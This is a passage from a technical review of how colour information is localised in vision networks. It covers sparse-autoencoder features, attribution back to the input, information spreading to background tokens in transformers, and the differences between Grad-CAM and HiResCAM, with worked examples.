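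Evidence from earlier layers is also indirect and points the same way. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports hand labels for about 6,600 latents across all layers of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. In the supervised model, colour latents were most common in the early layers, where latents mainly detected patterns within a single patch. One latent for L-shaped corners responded when the corner fell inside a patch but not when it was split between patches. Latents in later layers drew on wider context. Early colour latents are therefore probably localised, but none is as well documented as the corner latent.

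Later SAEs match outlined regions better than PatchSAE does. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) scored several methods on how well their latents lined up with object parts in one dataset and with labelled objects and materials in another. PatchSAE's locality scores were 32.2 and 34.6, and CFM's were 44.3 and 44.5. None of these scores is for colour. CFM also smooths CLIP's patch features by pooling patches with similar content before passing them to the SAE. This makes the maps cleaner but moves information between positions, so a CFM map doesn't reliably show where CLIP itself had the colour.

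An SAE can also lose information. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with PatchSAE's reconstructions, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. If no latent carries a colour at the background positions, the colour may still be in the reconstruction error, $h(p) - \hat h(p)$. Running a colour probe on that error would check for this.

### How an SAE can break up a localised colour

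The training objective above sums a separate loss for each patch. Shuffling the patches of an image, along with their latent activations, leaves the total unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't reward the SAE for using the same latent on neighbouring patches of the same red surface. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this helps explain a common defect of SAE maps, in which several latents share one concept and each has holes inside the object it should cover.

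They first checked that layout carries information in DINOv2's activations. A patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than an equal number of patches drawn at random from the same image. They then designed an SAE that uses the layout. It splits each patch's latent activations into a smooth part $s(p)$ and a local part $r(p)$. The cost of the smooth part includes

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{(p,q)} w_{pq}\,\lVert s(p) - s(q) \rVert^2,$$

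where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches, $w_{pq}$ is the weight of each pair and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Neighbours that use different latents now cost more. A matching term encourages the local part to differ between neighbours, so that it can represent edges and small objects.

On synthetic data with known concepts, the spatial version recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. That result averages over four types of SAE. The spatial version did better in every comparison for two types, in 98.7% for a third and in 85.7% for the fourth. Mencattini and colleagues built spatial structure into the data, which favours a method designed to detect it, although they did not generate the data from the exact model behind their SAE. For three of the four types, the spatial version also reconstructed the activations less accurately.

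Tests on real DINOv2 activations gave smaller but consistent gains. For one type of SAE, the best latent for each labelled class rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score. The study used general visual classes and did not test colour separately.

If colour latents fragment in the same way, both measures defined earlier can mislead. Suppose three latents cover 7, 7 and 6 of the mug's 20 positions, with no position shared, and each has a value of 5 wherever it is active. One of the two larger latents also responds to pale reflections and is active at nine positions on the table. Its overlap with the mug is 7/29 = 0.24, and most of its active positions are off the mug, so it looks scattered. The other two are active only on the mug, but their overlaps are just 0.35 and 0.30. Together, the three maps cover the whole mug. If the pale reflections look the same in the grey copy, subtracting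 the latents' values on that copy removes the nine stray positions, and the summed map has an overlap of 1.

An effective fraction well below the coloured fraction can be a sign of fragmentation. In the example, the two latents that are active only on the mug have effective fractions of 0.04 and 0.03, while the coloured fraction is 0.10. A feature that responds only to the edges of the coloured area would also have a low effective fraction, but its active positions would follow the outline.

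Adding latents together works only if the researcher chooses them using other images, for instance by measuring how much their activity drops when the colour is removed, because choosing the latents that best fill the mask would guarantee a good overlap. Alternatively, the researcher can map $w \cdot h(p)$ directly, where $w$ is a colour direction. This map does not depend on how an SAE divides the colour up. If it is compact and the latents' maps are patchy, the patchiness more likely comes from the SAE splitting the colour across latents.

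The spatial SAE should reduce the problem, but it introduces its own bias because it estimates the smooth part at each patch from the neighbouring patches, without using the patch itself. A single red patch on a grey table could therefore activate a smooth latent in the surrounding patches but not in the red patch itself. Reconstruction quality also fell most for fine spatial detail. Tests on small coloured objects therefore need an ordinary SAE or a simple colour direction for comparison.

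### Linking patch features to image-level features

A network may have a "red" feature in its summary of the whole image as well as several in its patch tokens. Benou and Riklin Raviv's local-global SAE is a way of connecting them. They train one SAE on CLIP's patch tokens and another on its image embedding, then fit a matrix $C$ that approximates each image-level latent from the patch-level ones:

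$$z_i \approx \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_j C_{ij}\,\bar A_j + b_i\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of image-level latent $i$ and $\bar A_j$ is the mean of patch-level latent $j$ over all positions. No entry of $C$ can be negative, and training drives more than 99% of them to zero, so each image-level latent has a short list of contributors. In a last stage, the researchers adjust the patch-level SAE and the matrix in turn to improve the fit.

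For example, an image-level "red" latent might have a weight of 2 on a patch-level red-paint latent and 1 on a patch-level red-fruit latent. If these patch-level latents have means of 0.51 and 0 for a photograph of the mug, their contributions are 1.02 and 0. The researcher would then examine the map of the red-paint latent.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the links on animals and objects with labelled parts, such as a bird and its wings. The learned matrix recovered the known pairs with an F1 score of 0.893, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.714 for a method that counts how often latents occur together. Pooling with the maximum instead of the mean lowered the score to 0.36, mainly because the matrix then missed most of the true links. The patch-level latents also scored 49.1 and 50.7 for locality on the same two datasets, better than CFM's latents.

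The matrix can show which patch features to examine for colour, but not whether they are localised, because it takes only their means as input. The last training stage also changes the patch-level latents to suit the image-level ones, so it makes sense to compare the patch-level latents' maps before and after that stage.

The links are also approximations fitted from outside CLIP, and may not follow the route that CLIP uses. Benou and Riklin Raviv suppressed individual patch-level latents inside the outline of the object part each one matched. For the snake-body latent, this lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7 percentage points on average. Suppressing the same latents outside the outline had much less effect. But they passed each change through the fitted matrix to a classifier trained on the image-level latents, not through CLIP's remaining layers. The experiment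 therefore shows that position matters to their model of CLIP. Testing CLIP itself would require changing the patch tokens and running the rest of the network.

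## Tracing a colour response back to the part of the image that caused it

Overlap scores and effective fractions describe where a colour feature is active, but not which pixels made it active. To identify those pixels, a researcher has to trace the response back through the network to the input.

### How colour evidence reaches another position

Convolutions spread a signal gradually, as receptive fields widen from layer to layer. A coloured object can therefore easily cause a response just outside its edges, but causing one on the far side of the image requires many layers or large strides.

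Attention has no such limit. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) separates two parts of an attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each attention layer. The attention weights determine which tokens exchange information, and the value-output matrix determines what information moves between them. In the paper's example, a head takes "redness" from a patch showing an apple and adds it to the class token.

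The receiving token can also be a patch. Suppose a table token with a redness of 0 gives a weight of 0.5 to a mug token with a redness of 8, and the matrix passes redness on unchanged. After one layer, the table token has a redness of 4, even though none of its own pixels are red.

### The Causal Feature Explanation method

Han and colleagues designed a method for tracing such responses, which they call Causal Feature Explanation. It explains one activation in one image at a time:

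1. Choose a sparse-autoencoder latent and find the token where it is most active.
2. Treat that single activation as the output to explain.
3. Pass it backwards through the SAE's encoder and then through the transformer, dividing it among the inputs at each step, until every image patch has a score.
4. Take the patches with the highest scores as the effective receptive field of that activation.
5. Check the scores by inserting patches into a blank image, highest score first, and measuring how quickly the activation recovers.

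Here, "effective receptive field" means the region that influences a single feature in a single image, which can be far from the active token. Luo and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the region that usually influences a unit.

For step 3, Han and colleagues mainly use AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention. It divides each value among the inputs that produced it, according to how much each contributed. In the example above, the table token's redness of 4 came entirely from the mug token, so AttnLRP assigns all of it to that token. They also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and KernelSHAP (which estimates scores from many images with different patches hidden).

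The insertion test compares ranking patches by attribution with ranking them by activation. Suppose a feature has a value of 8 on a table token in the full photograph. Attribution ranks the mug's four patches first, while activation ranks four table patches first and the mug's patches next.

| Patches inserted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response, attribution order | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
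| Response, activation order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The average response is 6.75 in the first row and 2.75 in the second, so attribution finds the evidence sooner. The published score, the area under the insertion curve, is also higher when the evidence is found sooner.

A good insertion score means that the chosen patches are enough to restore the response, but not that their colour is responsible, because inserting the mug's patches adds its shape as well as its red. Repeating the attribution at the same token on a grey copy of the photograph would help to separate the two. The blank canvas is also poorly suited to colour features that compare a surface with its surroundings. They may respond differently when those surroundings are missing, and the result could depend on whether the canvas is black or grey.

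### How often activity and evidence come apart

Han and colleagues applied the method to CLIP ViT-L/14, training a separate SAE for each layer on 500 million ImageNet patches. Attribution recovered the activations much better than ranking patches by activation did, and AttnLRP was the best of the four attribution methods. Attribution was modestly better even for localised features.

They then went through the first 100 features of each layer by hand and marked those whose most active patches did not match their effective receptive fields. The few such features before layer 9 were active only on the class token. The number rose sharply in later layers and peaked at layer 22, where about 14% of the features were non-localised. Many of these represented abstract or composite ideas, such as "three" or "knight in armour". The "despair" feature mentioned in the first section depended on both the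 spilled pills and a frowning face.

Most of the late features they checked were therefore still active near their evidence. The share that were not, 14%, is only a rough estimate. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective, and even if the features had been a random sample, 14 cases out of 100 would be compatible with a true share of about 8% to 22%. The sample probably wasn't random, because the SAEs were of the Matryoshka type, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so the first features tend to be the most general.

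There is also no separate count for colour features. The share among them could be much lower if they behave more like textures than like "three". Features for the colour of the light, or for the overall tint of a photograph, could raise it.

### The 2026 follow-up

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, kept the acronym but renamed the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. They now describe its results as "attributional evidence", which is fairer because attribution estimates a contribution without changing anything in the image.

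In a colour example from the new study, attribution traced a class-token feature labelled "Green Image" to green areas across the whole scene. An activation map can't show where the evidence for such a feature lies. The result fits a feature that pools colour over the picture better than one that detects a single green object, but one example can't establish how common such features are.

Kim and colleagues also cover convolutional networks, using a method called Sharing Ratio Decomposition. If $v_j$ is the vector of all channel values at position $j$, and $\hat v_{i \to j}$ is the part of it that came from position $i$ in an earlier layer, the share credited to $i$ is

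$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\hat v_{i \to j} \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}.$$

If position 1 contributes (3, 0) and position 2 contributes (0, 4), then $v_j$ = (3, 4) and the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The evidence map for $j$ is 0.36 times the map for position 1 plus 0.64 times the map for position 2. Repeating this layer by layer leads back to the pixels.

These shares describe the whole vector, including its information about shape and texture. If the first channel carried colour in this example, all of the colour would have come from position 1, even though position 1 gets the smaller share. A study of colour in a convolutional network therefore needs to attribute the colour feature itself.

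### Object information in background tokens

Several studies from 2026 indicate that transformers often move information about an object into the tokens of its background, but none measures colour separately.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* found that the patches scoring highest for similarity to the class token in a supervised ViT-B/16 were mostly background. To test whether the network relied on those patches to classify the image, the researchers masked them in the input and ran the network again. Accuracy stayed about the same with up to 70% of the patches masked, and rose slightly at some settings. Masking the lowest-scoring patches instead lowered accuracy by up to 60%.

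The network therefore didn't need the pixels under the high-scoring tokens to recognise the object. The researchers conclude that information about the object had spread to the background. The masking result doesn't quite prove this, because a token can resemble the class token for reasons unrelated to the object. Karjauv's experiment tested the idea more directly, because blacking out the object removed much of the background's response to the object's class.

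Restricting each token's attention to a small window around it made the highest-scoring patch more likely to lie inside the object's bounding box. In a small transformer, the rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so exchanging information between distant tokens had helped the classifier.

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, identify one route for this spread, in which the class token collects information from the whole image and patch tokens can then receive it from the class token. They studied DINOv2-L/14 on 100 photographs and focused on "rogue" tokens, defined as background patches that receive more of the class token's attention than any object patch does.

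The order of events fits this account. By layer 15, rogue tokens were directing 40% of their attention to the class token. Their vectors began to grow unusually long around layer 17, and the class token began to attend more to them than to other tokens around layers 18 to 20.

Ma and colleagues then capped the attention that any patch could give to the class token. If a patch gives the class token 0.4 of its attention and the cap is 0.1, the excess goes to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, which multiplies each weight by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

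| Cap | Average length of rogue tokens | Average length of object tokens | Class token's attention to rogue tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 57 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 51 | 0.115 |

The steady change with each tighter cap is good evidence that the route contributes to the abnormal tokens, but it isn't the whole cause, because they were still more than twice as long as the object tokens when the route was closed. For colour, this suggests a two-step path in which the mug's red goes first to the class token and then to a patch of table.

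A more direct path may also exist. Kumar and Jain found that how much a background token changed was associated with how much its input from object tokens changed, though they treat this only as a correlation. They also found that the extra sensitivity of background near objects peaked in the middle layers, weakened or reversed at the output, and was absent in untrained networks. A colour map from the last layer could therefore miss a spread that is visible in the middle layers.

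Background tokens sometimes matter to later processing. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that information about the order of objects is spread over background tokens. To change the order that the vision encoder passed on, the researchers had to replace the tokens in a whole strip of the image, not only the objects' own tokens, with tokens from another image.

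Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and found some that they call "Elsewhere" features. These are active across much of the image except on a particular object, and their activity disappears when that object is masked out. They suggest that such a feature may mean that the object is present but not at this position. If a colour feature worked like this with a mug covering 20 of 196 positions, its overlap with the mug would be zero and its effective fraction 0.90, yet all of its activity would depend on the mug.

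Register tokens can hold colour information that a patch map misses. In a blog post, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe hundreds of features that are active only on the registers and represent properties of the whole scene, including its illumination. They found only one feature specific to the class token. Dropping the registers before drawing a map, as the previous section recommends, is right for measuring localisation, but a researcher looking for the colour of the light should examine them first.

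### Whether patch tokens can be read in place

Researchers often interpret a patch token as if it were the class token. In CLIP, they compare each patch token with a text such as "a photo of an elephant" and draw the similarities as a map. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) argues that training does not guarantee that such a map will show where the elephant is.

A model counts as aligned if its average score on the object is higher than its average score on the background in at least two thirds of a large set of photographs, and inverted if this happens in less than one third. Models in between count as unexplainable. Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two unexplainable and four inverted. All 26 models trained to match images with text were inverted. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the object scored higher in only 4.3% of images. The inverted classifiers still classified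 well, so poor performance does not explain the inversion.

Their theoretical argument uses a small transformer that can reach the same optimal output with different weights. A simplified version shows how. Let $s_p$ be the evidence for a class at patch $p$, and let the patch token hold $s_p/\alpha$. An attention layer adds $\alpha$ times the sum of all patch tokens to every token. A class token that starts at zero then holds $S = \sum_p s_p$, and each patch token holds $S + s_p/\alpha$. If the evidence is 4 at one object patch and 1 at each of three background patches, then:

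| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Background patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| −1 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 7 | 7.04 | 7.01 |

The output is 7 in every row, so the training loss is the same for each. The patch map is aligned in the first row, inverted in the second and almost flat in the third. Schaffer and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial images and found that different random starts could produce different types of map from the same data.

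This matters for colour because comparing CLIP's patch tokens with the word "red" is an obvious way to draw a colour map. If colours behave like object classes, which Schaffer and colleagues did not test, the map could be bright everywhere except on the mug.

The argument concerns one way of reading the tokens, not whether they contain local information. In every row of the table, the object's patch has a different value from the others, so a probe trained on patch tokens could find it. Schaffer and colleagues limit their claim to decoding without trained probes or gradients, so their result doesn't directly undermine maps of a colour direction or SAE latent learned from the patch tokens. Veikherman and colleagues' results also show that colour can be readable at the object, at least in the two larger vision-language models they studied.

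Experiments on the architecture strengthen the reply. Ma and colleagues found that blocking attention from patches to the class token improved object discovery and segmentation in trained models without retraining. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, trained DINOv2 models with separate normalisation weights for the class token and the patches. The average segmentation score rose from 64.5 to 65.6, while classification accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Local information survives in these networks, and limiting how much it mixes with global information makes it easier to use.

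Schaffer and colleagues advise checking each model before trusting this kind of map, and the reply doesn't change that advice. DINOv2-L/14, the model that Ma and colleagues studied most closely, is one of the two that Schaffer and colleagues class as unexplainable. It is not yet known whether closing the route from the class token would make the model aligned.

### Splitting CLIP's output by head and position

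Another way to avoid the problem is to measure what each patch contributes to the class token, instead of what the patch token resembles. In the simplified example, the contribution of patch $p$ is $\alpha \cdot s_p/\alpha = s_p$, so the object's patch contributes most whatever $\alpha$ is.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, showed how to calculate such contributions for a CLIP vision transformer. Every layer adds its result to the class token, and every attention head's result is a sum over tokens. The final image vector is therefore

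$$M = P z_0 + \sum_{l,m,p} c_{l,m,p} + \sum_l P u_l, \qquad c_{l,m,p} = P\,a_{l,m}(p)\,W_{l,m}\,h_{l-1}(p).$$

Here $z_0$ is the class token's starting vector, $P$ is the final projection, and $u_l$ is the contribution of the part of layer $l$ that transforms each token separately. The second sum runs over layers $l$, heads $m$ and tokens $p$, including the class token itself. In each term of that sum, $a_{l,m}(p)$ is the class token's attention to token $p$, $W_{l,m}$ is the head's value-output matrix, and $h_{l-1}(p)$ is token $p$ from the previous layer.

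CLIP also normalises its tokens, which is not a linear step, but the split remains exact if the researcher records the mean and spread used for each image and treats normalisation as a fixed shift and rescaling. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that the split is fairly simple for standard vision transformers but needs more work for those with other forms of attention. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies it to versions of CLIP with a convolutional encoder, at the final attention layer, which pools the grid. Those networks have few heads for the number of concepts they represent, so the study also separates the contributions of individual units.

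Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers supplied most of the direct contributions. To label a head, they searched 3,498 descriptions for the one that accounted for the most variation in the head's output, removed that description's direction and repeated the search. In ViT-L/14, they identified head 11 of layer 22 as a colour head, with top descriptions that included "Image with a red color", "Sepia-toned photograph" and "Minimalist white backdrop". When they used only this head to search for images similar to one with black-and-white objects, the search returned other images with black-and-white objects.

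CLIP also keeps colour information outside that head. Gentile and colleagues analysed the value-output matrices of the same type of model without using any images, and found a direction for reds in head 8 of layer 23. The descriptions closest to that direction included "red telephone" and "red background". A map from one colour head may therefore miss colour information that reaches the output through another head.

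The labels describe each head's output summed over all positions, so they cannot show whether the colour is localised. To test that, a researcher can compare the contribution $c_{l,m,p}$ at each position with the text vector for "red", which produces a map. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this kind of map on objects, summing over all heads. It correctly classified 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 65.7% for raw attention weights. Schaffer and colleagues, by contrast, obtained inverted maps from CLIP's patch tokens. The methods also differ in that Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average map for all classes. Neither study gives a comparable score for colour.

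A position can also contribute to the output using evidence that came from elsewhere in the image. Suppose a colour head gives a weight of 0.1 to each of two mug tokens, with redness 8 and 9, and 0.4 to a table token that earlier layers have given a redness of 5. The contributions are 0.8, 0.9 and 2.0. More than half of the red in the head's output comes from the table token, although all of it started on the mug. Gandelsman and colleagues note that their method covers direct effects, not the exchange of information in earlier layers. The split therefore addresses readout, as described in the first section, but finding the evidence still requires attribution to the input.

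### What a spread-out colour map can mean

A colour feature that is active far from the colour can have several explanations, and the activation map alone doesn't distinguish them.

| Where the feature is active | Where attribution leads | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most positions | Coloured areas throughout the image | A diffuse feature that pools colour |
| Most positions | One coloured object | A diffuse feature that copies local evidence |
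| A few positions off the colour | The coloured object | A displaced feature |
| A few positions off the colour | Those same positions | A response to something else, such as a reflection |
| Everywhere except the object | The object | A feature of the "Elsewhere" type |

Attribution should start from several active positions, because the strongest one may not be typical. The image should also contain more than one red object. If the only one is a mug on a grey table, a feature that averages redness over the whole image and one that copies the mug's colour will both trace back to the mug. If there is also a red scarf twice the size of the mug, the averaging feature should trace one third of its activity to the mug and two thirds to the scarf, from every position, while the copying feature should still trace to the mug alone.

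## How Grad-CAM maps a colour response and where it misleads

Grad-CAM is simpler than attribution through every layer, which needs propagation rules that suit the architecture. It needs only one layer's activation maps and a single backward pass. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) to show which parts of an image matter for a network's decision, but it works for any differentiable number a network computes, including a colour response. Most of the resulting map's shape comes from the layer's activations, even though it looks like a map of where the colour is. Several steps of the calculation can also make a response look wider or narrower than it is.

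### The calculation

1. Choose one number $y$ that the network computes from the image, and one layer to map.
2. For every channel and position in that layer, calculate the gradient: how fast $y$ changes as that one activation increases.
3. Average each channel's gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each activation map by its weight and add the maps up.
5. Replace negative values with zero.
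6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, and rescale it so that the brightest point is 1.

With $N$ positions, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p)}, \qquad L(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(p)\right).$$

For example, a layer might have a 2×2 grid and two channels, one for red and one for table texture:

$$A_{\text{red}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{texture}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

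If the gradients average 0.25 for red and −0.2 for texture, the weighted sums are 2 and −0.8 in the top row and 0.5 and −0.8 in the bottom row. After step 5, only the left-hand column is above zero, and rescaling turns its values of 2 and 0.5 into 1 and 0.25.

Grad-CAM generalises the class activation maps (CAM) of Zhou and colleagues, which use the classifier's weights $w_k$ in place of $\alpha_k$. CAM works only if the mapped layer feeds directly into mean pooling and a linear classifier. In such a network the gradient is $w_k/N$ at every position, so the two methods give the same map after rescaling.

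### Choosing the number to explain

A class score, such as the score for "tomato", is the obvious choice for $y$, but a poor one for a question about colour. A map of that score can be bright on the tomato because of its colour, shape or stalk, but the map doesn't show which. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) makes the same point about aircraft: a bright patch over the fuselage doesn't show whether the network has separate features for geometry and for markings.

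A colour probe's score is a better target for Grad-CAM. If the researcher trained a linear probe on the mean-pooled activations of the mapped layer, the gradient for channel $k$ is $w_k/N$ at every position, and the map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h(p))/N$. This is the position-by-position probe score from the section on pooling, without the probe's constant and with negative values set to zero, so the researcher can compute it without gradients.

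It also matters whether $y$ is the probe's raw score or a probability. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. If $P_c$ is the probability of colour $c$ and $y_c$ its raw score, then

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A_k(p)} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_k(p)} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial A_k(p)}\right).$$

The second term subtracts the evidence for every colour, each weighted by that colour's probability. A map for the probability of "red" therefore shows what favours red over other colours, and features that red shares with orange may appear weaker. If the probe gives red a probability close to 1, the bracket is close to zero, and rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain.

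A third option is the response of a single colour unit, pooled over its activation map. If the unit lies deeper than the mapped layer, the Grad-CAM map shows where the earlier channels that raise its response are active. If the unit is in the mapped layer, the Grad-CAM map is redundant, as the next part shows.

In networks that answer questions about images, $y$ can be the score of an answer. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in a short companion paper also called *Grad-CAM*, asked one such network for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" covered the lower, red part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. Localised colour features would produce these maps, but the researchers chose this single picture as an illustration, and the question had already named the hydrant.

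### What averaging the gradient does to three simple colour responses

Suppose $y$ is the mean of a single red channel in the mapped layer:

$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p A_{\text{red}}(p).$$

The gradient is $1/N$ at every position of the red channel and zero in every other channel. The red channel's weight is therefore $1/N$, the other weights are zero, and the heat map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_{\text{red}}(p))/N$. After rescaling, this is the positive part of the red channel's activation map, so a matching Grad-CAM map adds no evidence to an activation map of the same unit. If the feature is displaced, so that red on the mug activates a corner of the table, the heat map highlights the corner and not the mug.

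Taking the maximum of the channel instead of its mean changes nothing, because the gradient is then 1 at the strongest position and 0 elsewhere, which still averages to $1/N$.

Now let a later layer use only the top-left position of a single-channel map:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = A(\text{top left}) = 4.$$

The gradient is 1 at the top left and 0 at the other three positions, so the weight is 1/4 and the Grad-CAM map is

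$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Three of the four positions light up, although the bottom two have no influence on $y$. The map is right about activity, since the channel really is active there, and wrong about readout. Multiplying the gradient and the activation at each position before doing anything else gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

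where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. This is HiResCAM, and here it shows exactly where $y$ came from.

Colour contrast causes the most serious failure. Suppose the red channel is 8 on the mug and 3 on the neighbouring patch of table, and a unit subtracts the second from the first to give $y = 8 - 3 = 5$. The gradient is +1 on the mug and −1 on the table, so the channel's weight, which is the average gradient, is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. The same happens with the double-opponent units described earlier. Each active position of such a unit contributes +1 and −1 to the gradient in the layer below, and these cancel when the gradient of the pooled response is averaged. An imbalance at the image border or a rounding error can still leave a tiny positive weight, and rescaling then turns a meaningless map into one of full brightness.

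HiResCAM gives 8 on the mug and −3 on the table, which add up to the correct 5. But if the researcher removes negative values for display, the picture no longer shows that the response depended on the table.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed the position-by-position product:

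$$H(p) = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p)}\,A_k(p).$$

HiResCAM is provably exact for the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. In such a network, $y$ is a weighted sum of the convolutional layer's activations plus a constant. The gradient of $y$ with respect to each activation is that activation's weight, so $H(p)$ is the part of the sum that comes from position $p$. If the network averages the activations over positions before the fully connected layer, as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets do, the weights are the same at every position, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. For networks with several fully connected layers, or for earlier layers, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to be exact.

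To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM where they differ, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without mean pooling and trained them on photographs of 20 object classes. The average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on class and network. HiResCAM's distance was zero, which the proof already guaranteed.

They also asked people to compare the two maps for 250 image-class pairs. Five people answered each of three questions about every pair, which gave 3,750 judgements. For most classes, people more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14% the HiResCAM map. For potted plants, only 22% called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 68% the HiResCAM map, so Grad-CAM doesn't always exaggerate spread.

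Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines than HiResCAM's did. With the ResNet, the average intersection over union was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and an accurate map would then show the tracks. The same applies to colour. If a network determines a red mug's colour by comparing it with the table, the heat map should include the table, even if a map covering only the mug would look neater.

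Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrated the error with a network that cannot use part of its input. They trained a VGG16 on ImageNet with all the weights from the bottom nine of the last layer's 14 rows to the classifier fixed at zero. The receptive fields of the remaining rows extend into the image area below them, so only the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the network's answer. The network classified 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

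They then made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible strip. They measured the strip's share of each heat map's strength, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared values.

| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
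| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients differently when averaging them, and Eigen-CAM uses only the main pattern in the activations. The invisible strip can light up for the same reason as in the 2×2 example. A channel that gets a positive weight from the visible animal keeps that weight in the strip. A red object in the strip could light up in the same way if the visible part contained red that mattered to the prediction.

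HiResCAM made a different error, leaving the bottom 61% of the image blank when only the bottom 24% could not affect the output. The pixels in between influenced the output through positions higher up the grid. HiResCAM can therefore identify exactly which grid positions the classifier uses and still miss pixels that supplied the evidence.

### Layer, enlargement and rescaling

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layers, which combine information about objects with a spatial grid, and found that maps from shallower layers distinguished classes less well. A compact map of a colour response is also more informative in a late layer than in an early one. Early layers have small receptive fields, so colour information can spread only a short distance and a compact map is almost inevitable.

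But late layers have coarse grids. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out that a map cannot show detail finer than one cell, and that a target covering a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho N$ of the grid's $N$ cells. They argue that the target needs about four cells, two in each direction, because the peak of the enlarged map must lie at a cell centre and a smaller target can fall between centres. In their experiments, using a finer layer stopped improving the result once the target occupied between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. The 32-pixel red square from the section on activation maps occupies four cells of a 14×14 grid but only one cell of a 7×7 grid, which is too few.

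Enlarging the map to the size of the image then blurs the cell. Software usually fills in the pixels between cell centres by bilinear interpolation, which gradually blends the nearest values. On a 7×7 grid over a 224-pixel image, a single active cell away from the border produces a glow 64 pixels wide and 64 pixels high, because its value fades to zero only at the centres of the neighbouring cells. A response confined to 2% of the grid therefore highlights 8% of the image.

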